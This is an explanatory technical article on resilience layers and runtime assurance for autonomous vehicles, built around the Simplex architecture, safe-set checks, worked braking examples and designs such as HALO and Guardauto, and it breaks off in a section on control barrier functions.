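# Resilience Layers Between Autonomy Software and a Vehicle's Sensors and Actuators

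## What a resilience layer does and what it must survive

A resilience layer is a small, trusted component between the software that decides how an autonomous vehicle moves and the vehicle's sensors and actuators. It can check, change or replace the data and commands that pass between them. Engineers add this layer because they cannot verify the decision software, which is large and changes often. Much of that software consists of neural networks, which learn correlations from examples and can fail on inputs unlike those examples. The layer is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly and sometimes prove correct. The idea has many names in the literature, including runtime assurance, safety filtering and the Simplex architecture, a design that pairs a complex controller with a simple fallback.

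### The control loop

An autonomous car or drone works in a loop. Its sensors measure its surroundings and its own motion. They include cameras, radar, satellite positioning, gyroscopes, and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The autonomy engine, meaning all the complex software between the sensors and the actuators, turns the readings into driving or flying commands. Actuators such as the steering, brakes and motors carry out the commands. The vehicle then moves, and the next readings reflect the movement.

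*Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveys resilience in cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls a physical process. It divides the autonomy engine into perception, planning and control. Perception builds and updates a model of the surroundings. Planning covers the whole trip, the next few seconds and the next fraction of a second. Control turns the planned path into steering, acceleration and braking, on a timescale of a few milliseconds.

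Errors can grow as they travel round this loop. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of fault tolerance in the same class of machines, gives the example of a drone whose gyroscope has a small bias. The bias enters the drone's estimate of its rotation, the controller corrects for a rotation that is not happening, and the drone loses stability even though nothing in the software has broken.

A layer can guard the sensor path, which carries readings into the autonomy engine, the actuator path, which carries commands out of it, or both. *SpecGuard* (2024), a recovery system for small autonomous vehicles, guards the sensor path. It reconstructs the vehicle's position and attitude to limit the effect of corrupted readings. In its tests, the reconstructed values had a lower error than those from fusing several sensors or from a learned noise filter. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous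 Driving* (2026) guards the actuator path. One part tracks the distance and time to a collision and the margin to the road's edge. A separate monitor checks each high-level command before the car carries it out, and can reject even a command that is safe for the moment if it would gradually make the mission infeasible. After a rejection, a simpler fallback controller takes control of the car.

### Five jobs and a braking car

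The work of a full resilience layer comes down to five jobs: observe, judge, substitute or block, fall back, and hand back.

Observing means reading the sensor data, the commands, or both, and often monitoring the health of the components. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) mentions checks for missing "heartbeats" (signals that a component sends at intervals while it is running) and checks that incoming values are within a reasonable range.

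Judging is the monitor's job, and a simple case shows what it has to get right. A car travels at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m

The layer must therefore act before the gap falls below 33.3 m. At 30 m the car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken a rule but is certain to. They distinguish the states that are acceptable at this moment from the safe set, the states from which the fallback controller can always avoid harm. A monitor that checks only whether the current state is acceptable reacts too late. Delays and measurement errors increase the required gap beyond 33.3 m.

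The relation also works in reverse. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a design that protects cars against missed obstacles, determines a car's highest safe speed from its braking ability and the distance at which a detector is certain to register an obstacle.

Braking at 100 m every time would be a simple way to make the car safer, but it would cause false interventions, which are overrides when the autonomy engine was behaving safely. The designers of Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and finally to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions can reasonably come last because pilots lose the system's protection if false interventions lead them to switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single needless pull-up would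 probably lead pilots to do so.

Some layers check more than one thing. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one monitor that checks whether an automated vehicle is behaving correctly and another that checks whether the current scene resembles anything from development and testing. An unfamiliar scene can trigger a reaction even if the vehicle has behaved correctly so far.

When the monitor rejects a command or reading, the layer blocks it or substitutes a better one, such as a braking command for an accelerating one or an estimated position for a corrupted reading. If the trouble lasts longer than one command, a fallback controller takes over. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "recovery controller" for one that performs a single emergency manoeuvre and then gives control back as soon as it can. A reversionary controller instead finishes the rest of the task, less well but with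 better assurance.

The layer's last job is hand-back, which means returning control to the autonomy engine. An unlatched layer does this as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe set, so an engine that is still faulty can drive it straight back to the boundary. A latched layer waits for a separate condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, while *Connected Dependability Cage* requires a human safety operator to confirm that the problem is over.

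Not every design does all five. Bagchi and colleagues recommend resets that restart the whole computer from trusted software without waiting for any sign of trouble, because a monitor may detect an intruder too late. Such a layer skips most of the judging, but each reset causes downtime.

### Faults and attacks

A fault is an accidental defect or breakdown in hardware, software or data, while an attack is deliberate interference by someone who may adapt to the defence. Usage varies. Bulusu calls any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal a fault, and treats attacks as faults that somebody has induced. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) adds unexpected inputs as a separate category, for cases where every part works but something happens that nobody planned for.

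*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles that run on learned software, points out that deliberate interference and a chance reflection can produce the same perceptual failure. The car brakes or crashes the same way in either case, so the difference can be invisible from inside the vehicle.

Much of safety engineering relies on the probability of random failures, but an attacker causes failures deliberately. Suppose a distance sensor fails on one trip in a thousand. Two such sensors, if they fail independently, fail together on one trip in a million. The second adds little protection against someone who knows how to deceive that model of sensor, because whatever deceives the first is likely to deceive the second. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) makes the general point that redundant sensors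 help against random disturbances but are ineffective against an attack on a particular sensor by someone who knows it in advance.

The same problem affects the monitor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines the published guarantees for layers that override a learned controller. Those guarantees assume that the monitor either reads the true state or makes random errors at a measurable rate, but errors introduced by an attacker have no such rate. The paper covers mobile networks, but the gap is in the general form of the guarantee, so it also applies to a car if an attacker can alter the readings its monitor uses.

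### Stopping and carrying on

In the 2026 survey, Bagchi and colleagues define resilience as the ability to maintain critical functions and safety during adverse events. These events include attacks, environmental disruptions, unintended interactions with people, and natural failures in hardware, software or the interfaces between them. The definition requires both continued function and safety. A car that stops at the first sign of trouble may be safe, but it no longer provides transport, and stopping in a motorway lane may also be unsafe.

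The safety layer in *Perception Simplex* can override the driving software only by bringing the car to a full stop. Four years later, some of the same researchers wrote in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) that this restriction can make the car overly cautious. They proposed a design in which the learned software first gets a chance to recompute its action within the safe limits. Tsai and colleagues went further towards keeping the vehicle operating, with a system on a small test car that quickly detects a blinded depth camera or altered perception software and switches to backup modules.

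A ground vehicle or a hovering drone can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its equivalent of stopping is to circle in a clear patch of sky. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (2020) treats the right response to an attack as an open question that depends on the machine. A flying robot that loses satellite positioning may need to keep navigating, while a household robot may do better to stop and wait.

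Designers rarely aim for full performance. The 2026 survey describes "just good enough" recovery, which preserves the functions that safety or security depends on and gives up the rest. This standard is sensible, but the designer must still decide what counts as enough, since a layer that is excellent at stopping the vehicle may be poor at helping it finish the journey.

### Three threat cases

What a layer must survive depends on which part of the loop is lying or broken. Three cases cover most of the ground:

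1. False sensor data, with healthy software.
2. Failed or compromised software, with true sensor data.
3. A failed or compromised resilience layer or actuator.

A defence against one of these may do little against another, as the braking car shows. In the case of false sensor data, a fault or an attack makes the distance reading 10 m too long. When the true gap is 33.3 m, the monitor receives 43.3 m, so it accepts every command and orders the brakes 10 m too late. The autonomy engine and the command check have both worked as designed. A check on the readings themselves might have helped, for instance one that computes the residual, the difference between a reading and the value that a model of the vehicle predicts.

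The software can also fail while the sensor readings are correct. For example, the autonomy engine might command acceleration with the obstacle 40 m ahead. The check on the readings correctly raises no alarm, because the sensors are working. The command check can catch the failure without identifying whether the cause was a programming error, an intruder or a neural network that overlooked a lorry.

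In the last example, the monitor can act on the overlooked lorry only if it has its own way of detecting lorries. If it takes its list of obstacles from the autonomy engine, it receives false data when the engine misses one, as in the first case. Bansal and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for a similar reason, earlier safety layers, which protected control and planning, did not address gross perception failures. Their own safety layer therefore runs a separate, classical obstacle detector on the LiDAR data.

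Neither check protects the vehicle if the layer or an actuator breaks. Even when the sensor readings are accurate and the monitor's decision would be correct, the vehicle won't brake if the computer that should send the command has crashed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. That protection is lost if an operating system fault crashes the fallback controller or the module that chooses between controllers. Even if the command arrives, the brakes may deliver only half their force, which doubles the stopping distance. *RobResilience* (2026) studies actuator failures in a simulated robot whose devices halt, run too slowly or too fast, drive backwards or lose grip, while a module checks for compromise at every control step.

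This last case raises the question of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the layer's guarantee to hold. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and warn that a layer adds components that can fail or be attacked. They advise leaving the layer out when a simple controller could do the whole job.

Other divisions are possible. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* lists attacks on digital control, attacks on the interpretation of sensor data, and physical damage to actuators. This is close to the same division, but it has no separate category for a layer that fails. Bulusu uses finer categories, which also separate wrong values from wrong timing, and concludes that no single defence covers them all. For example, a monitor that keeps software to its permitted sequence of instructions does not protect against a spoofed sensor, and an anomaly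 detector that compares sensors may miss a change in how the vehicle itself responds.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every situation that its model describes, including ones nobody would think to test, but nothing outside the model. Abdi and colleagues assume that faults do not alter sensor readings, so their guarantee does not cover false sensor data. Hobbs and colleagues state the general rule that the guarantee is invalid when the real vehicle departs significantly from the model.

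Simulation lets engineers deliberately cause failures that would be too dangerous or too rare to test on a road, a practice known as fault injection. Bansal and colleagues tested *Perception Simplex* this way, making the simulated car's main perception miss obstacles. Such a trial shows how the layer responds to a missed obstacle, but not how often real perception misses one. A simulator can also make the task easier than it would be in reality. The one in *RobResilience* gives the coordinating software direct access to the objects in the scene, which no real robot has.

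Tests on a physical vehicle include real sensor noise, delays and tyres, but they usually involve a small vehicle, a short list of conditions and an attack that the experimenters chose. A red team, a group of testers engaged to attack a system to find its weaknesses, removes the last limitation because its members can change their approach when the first one fails. If the team breaks into the system, it has proved that a weakness exists, but a failure to break in shows only that this team did not succeed with the time and access it had.

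Service records can show that a layer works in an emergency nobody staged. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, and Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. One rescue is not enough to calculate a success rate. The record must also include needless activations, missed emergencies and hours flown, and even a long record may contain no attacks.

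Accident reports give the most detail about how a particular vehicle failed, but they are the least likely to be a representative sample. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues tabulated four fatal collisions that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the driving system did not detect an object in the car's path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a barrier that absorbs impacts). In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. They left out many other deaths because there was no public report, and they caution that the lapses in the table did not necessarily cause the crashes.

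## Where the layer sits and how it takes control

Most resilience layers are variations on the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller (the autonomy engine, in an autonomous vehicle), a simple fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses which controller's command reaches the actuators.

### Using simplicity to control complexity

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The architecture is a few years older; *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates its development to about 1997.

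*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives a simple illustration using two programs that sort a list. One is very fast but too complicated to verify. The other, bubble sort, is slow but short enough to prove correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in one pass that they are in order. If they are not, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program contains, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting.

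Driving has no such check, because a monitor often cannot establish that a steering command is the right one. Sha proposed an easier test, which is whether the simple controller could still handle the machine's state after the command is carried out. If it might not be able to, the decision module rejects the command. The module passes every other command, including poor ones, so Simplex protects against disaster but does not make the vehicle drive well.

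Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the older laws can keep it stable.

### The path of one command

The braking car from the previous section, which needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, shows the sequence. Suppose the controllers issue a command every tenth of a second, so the car covers 2 m between commands.

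1. The sensors report a gap of 36 m to both controllers and to the decision module.
2. The autonomy engine commands a constant speed. The fallback controller computes its own command, full braking. Both controllers compute an output in every cycle, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) explains, so the braking command is ready if the decision module needs it.
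3. The decision module predicts what would happen if the engine's command ran for one interval and the fallback controller took over afterwards, a check that Abdi and colleagues describe. The gap would shrink to 34 m, which is enough to stop in, so the engine's command goes to the actuators.
4. In the next cycle the gap is 34 m, and the same command would reduce it to 32 m. The decision module discards it and sends the braking command instead. The car stops about 0.7 m from the obstacle.

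*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to avoid the prediction, which is to shrink the safe set by the largest change possible in one interval and switch once the current state is outside the smaller set. For this car, that means braking as soon as the gap is below 35.3 m.

Real designs sometimes omit even this margin. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe a layer they built for an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They acknowledge that a full guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, but their monitor checks only the present state because computing time was short and their estimate of the safe set was already cautious.

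None of these steps depends on how the autonomy engine works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace the engine without verifying the layer again. They also warn that the layer does not remove the need for some confidence in the engine.

### Four places for the layer

The easiest place to put a layer is inside the robot's messaging software. Many robots use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, in which programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a safety architecture for a driverless race car in which the monitors are ROS 2 nodes, like the programs they check. This gives the monitors easy access to the car's data. However, an intruder who controls the operating system could stop the monitors, and an intruder who controls a program with permission to send brake commands might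 not need to stop them.

A virtual machine gives stronger separation. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into isolated machines, lets the neural network run under ordinary Linux while the safety functions run elsewhere. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum system, the Linux virtual machine had no access to the angle sensors or the motor. It received the pendulum's state through one channel and returned a command through another. A microkernel, a minimal operating-system core such as seL4, can separate programs similarly.

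*Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses virtual machines and containers to split up Autoware, an open-source driving system. Containers are a lighter form of isolation in which programs share one operating-system kernel.

The layer can run on a separate chip so that it doesn't share a computer with the autonomy software. *S3A* (2012) describes moving the fallback controller and decision module to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Sha planned a similar step to make the trusted part immune to operating-system faults.

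The last place is beside the actuator, where a simple circuit can cap thrust or steering regardless of what the software commands. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, combine such a limiter with an FPGA gate for teams of drones and other machines. The software attaches a compact record to each proposed action, with fields such as the sender, the time, an expiry time and a confidence level. The gate releases a joint action only if the records arrived within the permitted time and any required human approval is present. It does not check whether the action is a good one, so a mistaken order that is on time and authorised would pass through to the limiter. The design is a concept, with no prototype or measured delay.

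The table compares the four placements. Its second column is inferred from how each design is built, because most of these projects did not test whether an attacker could bypass the layer.

| Placement | What an attacker must compromise to bypass it | What it can observe | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process in the messaging software (Harder and colleagues) | The operating system, or a program that can send actuator commands | Messages between programs, and whether each program is running | Usually one more message step |
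| Virtual machine or microkernel partition (Nesti and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) | The hypervisor or microkernel, or the trusted partition | Data and commands that pass through it; a hypervisor can also inspect the other machines | 10 microseconds or less for over 99% of round trips in the pendulum and rover project; 0.23 milliseconds more per position message in Guardauto |
| Separate computer or chip (*S3A*) | The second device, or a connection to the actuators that avoids it | Sensors connected to it, incoming commands and, in *S3A*, the state of the main computer | Transfer between the devices, plus the check |
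| Limiter beside the actuator (Borghoff and colleagues) | The limiter's circuit or settings, or the wiring behind it | The command and perhaps the actuator's state, but not the road | Probably very short; not yet measured |

A layer is generally harder to bypass when it is further from the autonomy engine, but it has less information. For example, a limiter can prevent excessive steering but cannot detect that a moderate turn leads into a wall. This is a good reason to combine placements.

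Guardauto's message delays matter little, since a car at 20 m/s travels only about 5 mm in the extra 0.23 milliseconds. Waiting for the autonomy engine can take much longer. In the pendulum, a full exchange, including the neural network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond deadline. The monitor therefore also checked whether a fresh command had arrived.

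### What makes a layer impossible to bypass

A layer must meet three conditions before engineers can rely on it against compromised software:

- Every message between the autonomy engine and the guarded hardware passes through it.
- Untrusted software cannot alter it.
- It is small enough to verify.

Computer-security engineers apply the same conditions to what they call a reference monitor, the component that enforces access rules in a secure operating system.

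Nesti and colleagues also built a layer for a small wheeled rover. The design met the first condition for motor commands but not for all sensor data. All motor commands and LiDAR data passed through the trusted virtual machine, but the camera was connected directly to the untrusted one. A misleading image could therefore reach the autonomy engine unchecked, although the layer would still use LiDAR data to check any resulting motor command.

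For the second condition, the rover's hypervisor provided two one-way memory buffers. The untrusted machine could write to one and only read the other. An intruder who took over that machine could send bad commands but could not rewrite the data the monitor had sent.

The third condition is harder to keep as a vehicle becomes more capable. The pendulum's trusted side ran on a small real-time operating system with one processor core and 256 MB of memory. The rover's trusted side needed two cores, a stripped-down Ubuntu Linux, ROS 2 and precompiled drivers from the device makers. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Although isolation kept the untrusted machine out, the trusted software was still too large to verify.

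Even if the layer meets all three conditions, it must also act in time. Sha lists timeliness as a separate requirement, alongside protection from faults in the complex software and a fallback that works despite the faults its designers expect. In the braking example, if a verified command arrives a tenth of a second late, the car travels another 2 m, but it had only 0.7 m to spare.

### What the monitors check

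The HALO layer ran on a full-size race car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for university teams. The car, a modified Indy Lights model, can reach about 175 miles per hour. HALO's monitors check whether programs are running, whether data are fresh and plausible, and whether the car's behaviour is safe.

If the program that selects the best position data stops sending heartbeats, the health monitor waits 500 milliseconds in case the message is late, then takes over by forwarding satellite positions itself. In one recorded incident, this kept the car running until the program that supplied those positions also crashed and the monitor ordered a stop.

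The time limit for each kind of data depends on how quickly its absence becomes dangerous. HALO stops the car after 500 milliseconds without satellite positioning, because at a typical 40 m/s the car travels 20 m on estimates alone in that time. It allows 10 seconds without contact from the team's base station and 25 seconds without a race-flag signal, since parts of the track have poor radio coverage. It also stops the car if the satellite receiver reports a position standard deviation above 35 cm, because a larger error could put the car into a wall.

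This last check relies on the receiver's own estimate of its accuracy, so it works when the receiver has a poor signal and reports it. A false position with a small reported error could pass, so the layer would need to compare the reading with another source to protect against an attacker. Harder and colleagues mention comparing readings between sensors and with earlier values as alternatives.

Checking behaviour requires task-specific rules. For example, after overtaking, the race car must be 30 m ahead of its opponent before it moves back to the inside line. In one recorded pass, the perception software repeatedly missed the opponent and sometimes reported that it was safely behind when it was not. HALO allows the move only when enough of the most recent distance readings agree, so a few false readings did not send the car across its opponent's path.

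Harder and colleagues rated unsafe behaviour as the most critical fault, since it could occur every time the car was on the track and could make the car crash. They expected a program crash no more than once a season. Checks for unsafe behaviour are also harder to reuse than checks for program crashes. A heartbeat check works for almost any program, but a rule about overtaking has to be rewritten for another vehicle or task.

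The evidence for HALO is one recorded example for each kind of fault. The team had too little track time to test every module systematically. The design also depends on its monitors working, although two of them check each other's heartbeats.

### One decision module or many guards

The original Simplex design has a single decision module, which can judge the state of the whole vehicle, but if that module fails, the protection is lost. Cheng and colleagues raise this objection to central layers in general and add that such layers are hard to upgrade. Guardauto instead divides Autoware into eight components, such as localisation, object tracking and path planning, and gives each its own guard.

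A guard first learns what its component normally does. It then looks for unusual memory or processor use, programs not on an approved list, and unusual requests to the operating system. The guard for the component that sends driving commands also checks the vehicle's internal network for messages that the autonomy engine did not issue.

Separate guards could easily identify the wrong component as faulty. If the program that combines camera and LiDAR data fails, object tracking receives bad input and may appear faulty too. Guardauto's guards therefore exchange reports along the flow of data. When a guard detects a problem, it waits until no component that supplies data to its own is reporting a failure. It then repairs its component only if the problem remains.

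Cheng and colleagues simulated five cases with one to four failed components, and the guards correctly identified the failed components each time. Clearing the failures took about 1.5 seconds with one failed component and 2.7 seconds with four. These times assume that a backup is already running and can take over in 0.65 seconds.

Guardauto distributes its decisions but still has a shared point of failure. Its guards run in the hypervisor's privileged control domain, and the design assumes that the hypervisor and the host operating system are trustworthy.

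The guards also monitor the software rather than the driving, so they would not intervene if a neural network overlooked a lorry while using normal amounts of memory and making only normal requests. A central decision module with its own view of the road could catch the resulting command, so the two approaches complement each other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture* describes an approach between the two, in which individual components have their own switching rules, derived from explicit assumptions about their surroundings.

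### From a corrected reading to a restart

Replacing a reading interferes least with the vehicle. HALO normally uses a position estimate that combines satellite and motion-sensor data and updates 100 times a second. In one recorded run, the uncertainty of this estimate rose just above the 35 cm limit, while the satellite position alone was still accurate to about 1 cm. HALO switched to the satellite position, which updates only 20 times a second, so the car slowed down but kept driving.

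Limiting a command changes the vehicle's behaviour but leaves the autonomy engine in control. The simplest method is clamping, which keeps any value inside the permitted range and moves any value outside it to the nearest limit. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth versions that adjust the value gradually as it approaches the limit.

The speed limit can vary with the surroundings. Nesti and colleagues' rover, which can travel at about 3 m/s, had to stay below 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and below 1 m/s when it came closer, and it stopped when it came closer still. When the experimenters simulated an attack that doubled the autonomy engine's speed commands, the rover weaved along a corridor, but the limits slowed it near the walls and it reached the end without a collision. Speed limits are well suited to this kind of attack, which did not test how the layer would handle a command to turn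 the wrong way at a permitted speed.

The next step is to switch to the fallback controller. On the race car the fallback is a controlled stop, because locking the brakes at high speed could make the car spin. HALO has three ways to stop the car, and the gentler two depend on software that may have failed. Normally it sets the target speed to zero and lets the speed controller brake. If the speed controller has crashed, the health monitor sends a moderate brake command. If the program that passes commands to the hardware has crashed too, the only option left is to shut off the engine.

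Restarting software can remove the cause of a fault, but it takes the longest. Guardauto needed an average of 4.64 seconds to start a backup component from scratch, and a car at 20 m/s covers about 93 m in that time. Cheng and colleagues measured this on a workstation that processed recorded driving data, so no vehicle needed steering during the restart. On the road, a fallback controller or a backup that is already running would have to take over until the restart finished. Cheng and colleagues traced most of the delay to a conflict between starting the backup and stopping the failed component at the same time, which engineers could largely avoid by doing one after the other.

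### Handing control back

If the layer is unlatched and the autonomy engine keeps driving back out of the safe set after regaining control, the car could alternate between braking and accelerating several times a second. This is uncomfortable and strains the machinery even if the car never hits anything, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

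The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The pendulum's monitor calculates an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1.

HALO uses similar delays. After a controlled stop, it keeps the target speed at zero until five seconds have passed without a stop signal. It also waits for several good estimates in a row before it returns to the faster position source. Such delays mean that a healthy autonomy engine takes longer to regain control after a false intervention.

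Hysteresis reduces the number of switches, but each one can still be abrupt. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) cite a pacemaker whose two controllers set heart rates of 65 and 120 beats per minute. A sudden jump between these rates can make the patient dizzy. In a car, passengers feel a sudden change of command as a jerk.

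Their alternative is to blend the two controllers' commands:

steering = W₁ × (learned controller's angle) + W₂ × (fallback controller's angle), where W₁ + W₂ = 1

If the learned controller has a weight of 0.8 and commands 10° right, and the fallback has a weight of 0.2 and commands 30° right, the car steers 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14° right. Ordinary Simplex is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other is 0.

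Ramakrishna and colleagues tested blending on a small remote-controlled car. A neural network steered from camera images, while the fallback used conventional image processing to find the lane markings. The car learned how much weight to give each one by trial and error, with rewards for going fast and staying near the centre of the track. The neural network's weight ended up at about 0.95 on straights and about 0.8 in bends. With these weights, the car left the track 60% less often than with the neural network alone, and it drove faster.

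This result is useful for steering, but blending gives up the main advantage of Simplex. The learned weights never gave the fallback more than a fifth of the control, so a proof about the fallback would not apply to the blended command. The fallback was unreliable in any case. At the highest test speed, 0.65 m/s, it left the track in bends ten times in ten laps, compared with eight for the neural network. The tests also used the track where the car had learned its weights.

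Averaging two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. If one controller steers 20° left around an obstacle and the other steers 20° right, averaging them equally sends the car straight into it. Ramakrishna and colleagues restrict their method to systems that can tolerate occasionally exceeding their limits, such as a model car that sometimes leaves the track. An abrupt switch to a verified fallback is better where a single violation could kill someone.

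## Proofs about blocking unsafe commands

A resilience layer on the actuator path can keep a vehicle safe indefinitely, whatever the autonomy engine commands. This holds if the layer knows the vehicle's true state, the vehicle moves as the layer's model predicts, and the fallback controller works. The proof takes only a few lines, but computing the check it relies on is harder, and so is making sure the assumptions are true.

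### The safe set and the one-step check

For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state consists of the gap d and the speed v. If the fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs v²/12 metres to stop, so the safe set is every state in which

h = d − v²/12 ≥ 0

The safety margin h is the gap that would remain once the car had stopped. It stays constant during full braking because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. A car that starts braking inside the safe set therefore never leaves it. Control engineers call this property forward invariance, and Hobbs and colleagues use it to define safety.

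The one-step check from the previous section accepts a command only if the vehicle would still be in the safe set at the end of the control cycle. A proof by induction shows that this is enough:

1. The vehicle starts in the safe set.
2. Suppose it is in the safe set at the start of some cycle. If the layer accepts the command, the vehicle ends the cycle in the safe set, because that is what the layer checked. If the layer rejects the command, the fallback controller acts, and it never takes the vehicle out of the safe set.
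3. Either way, the vehicle starts the next cycle in the safe set, so the same argument applies to that cycle and to every later one.

The proof does not depend on how the engine chose its command, so it covers commands caused by programming errors, neural-network mistakes or intruders. It does not apply to a vehicle that is already outside the safe set when the layer is switched on. It also shows only that the vehicle is in the safe set at the end of each cycle, and some vehicles could leave the set and return within a cycle. Hobbs and colleagues suggest dealing with this by predicting at shorter intervals or tightening the limits slightly.

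Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the cycle lasts 0.1 s, and the engine requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the end of the cycle:

- Distance covered: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
- New speed: 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
- Stopping distance from the new speed: 20.2² / 12 = 34.0 m

The layer allows the command only if the gap exceeds 2.01 + 34.0 = 36.0 m. Holding a constant speed requires only 35.3 m, so at a gap of 35.5 m the layer would allow the car to continue at 20 m/s but not to accelerate.

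### Three ways to compute the check

The car's safe set has a simple formula because its state has only two variables. For vehicles with more variables, an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 combinations, while eight give 10¹⁶. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests of a safety layer on a modified F-16, uses an aircraft model with eight variables. For complex vehicles, engineers therefore use approximations that leave out some safe states but include no unsafe ones.

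One approximation uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, much like an energy, that falls whenever the fallback controller is in charge. The states below a chosen value form a safe set, because the number cannot rise again under that controller. In the version that Abdi and colleagues describe, engineers approximate the vehicle's motion with linear equations. An optimisation program then produces the fallback controller and a matrix P, and the safe set is the ellipsoid

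xᵀPx < 1

where x is the list of state variables. Engineers have used this method for tasks as complicated as landing an F-16 automatically. They do the heavy computation in advance, so the layer only has to evaluate one short expression in each cycle.

The disadvantage is that an ellipsoid rarely fits the true safe set well, so the layer can intervene when it doesn't need to. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring whose position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Their ellipse, 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² < 1, covers about 69% of the permitted square. At position 0.9 and speed 0.3 the expression equals 1.125, so the layer would intervene before the weight reached that state. Yet from there the fallback controller would let the position rise only to 0.94 before bringing the weight back.

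Forward reachability replaces the fixed shape with a set that the layer recomputes in every cycle. The set contains every state the vehicle could reach over a short period, allowing for errors in the measurements and the model. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a one-tenth-scale racing car. The layer encloses the possible positions of the car and its opponent in boxes. If the car's boxes overlap the opponent's or an obstacle, a safety controller takes over.

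The induction applies only if the forecast includes the fallback manoeuvre as well as the requested command. When errors are small, the layer can simulate a single path that ends in a state known to remain safe, such as a standstill. The F-16's Auto GCAS similarly compares its projected pull-up with the terrain.

Reachability usually gives the engine more freedom than an ellipsoid. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reports that combining the two methods greatly enlarged the region where the main controller may act. But the layer has to finish the reachability calculation within the control cycle, and a loose approximation can still make it too cautious. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the layer kept a ground robot within the planned 0.9 m of its path, but the safe set was so conservative that the fallback controller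 had to stay in charge for 12.45 seconds at a time.

The Lyapunov and reachability checks either accept a command or replace it. A control barrier function can instead adjust the command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. It uses the margin h and requires that

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it may not shrink at all, so the vehicle cannot cross the boundary. The layer then solves an optimisation problem:

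minimise ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The search covers only commands that the actuators can deliver. For many vehicles, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so the search is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

For the braking car, let α(h) = γh, where γ is a number the designer chooses. The inequality then sets an upper limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ −6 + 6γh/v

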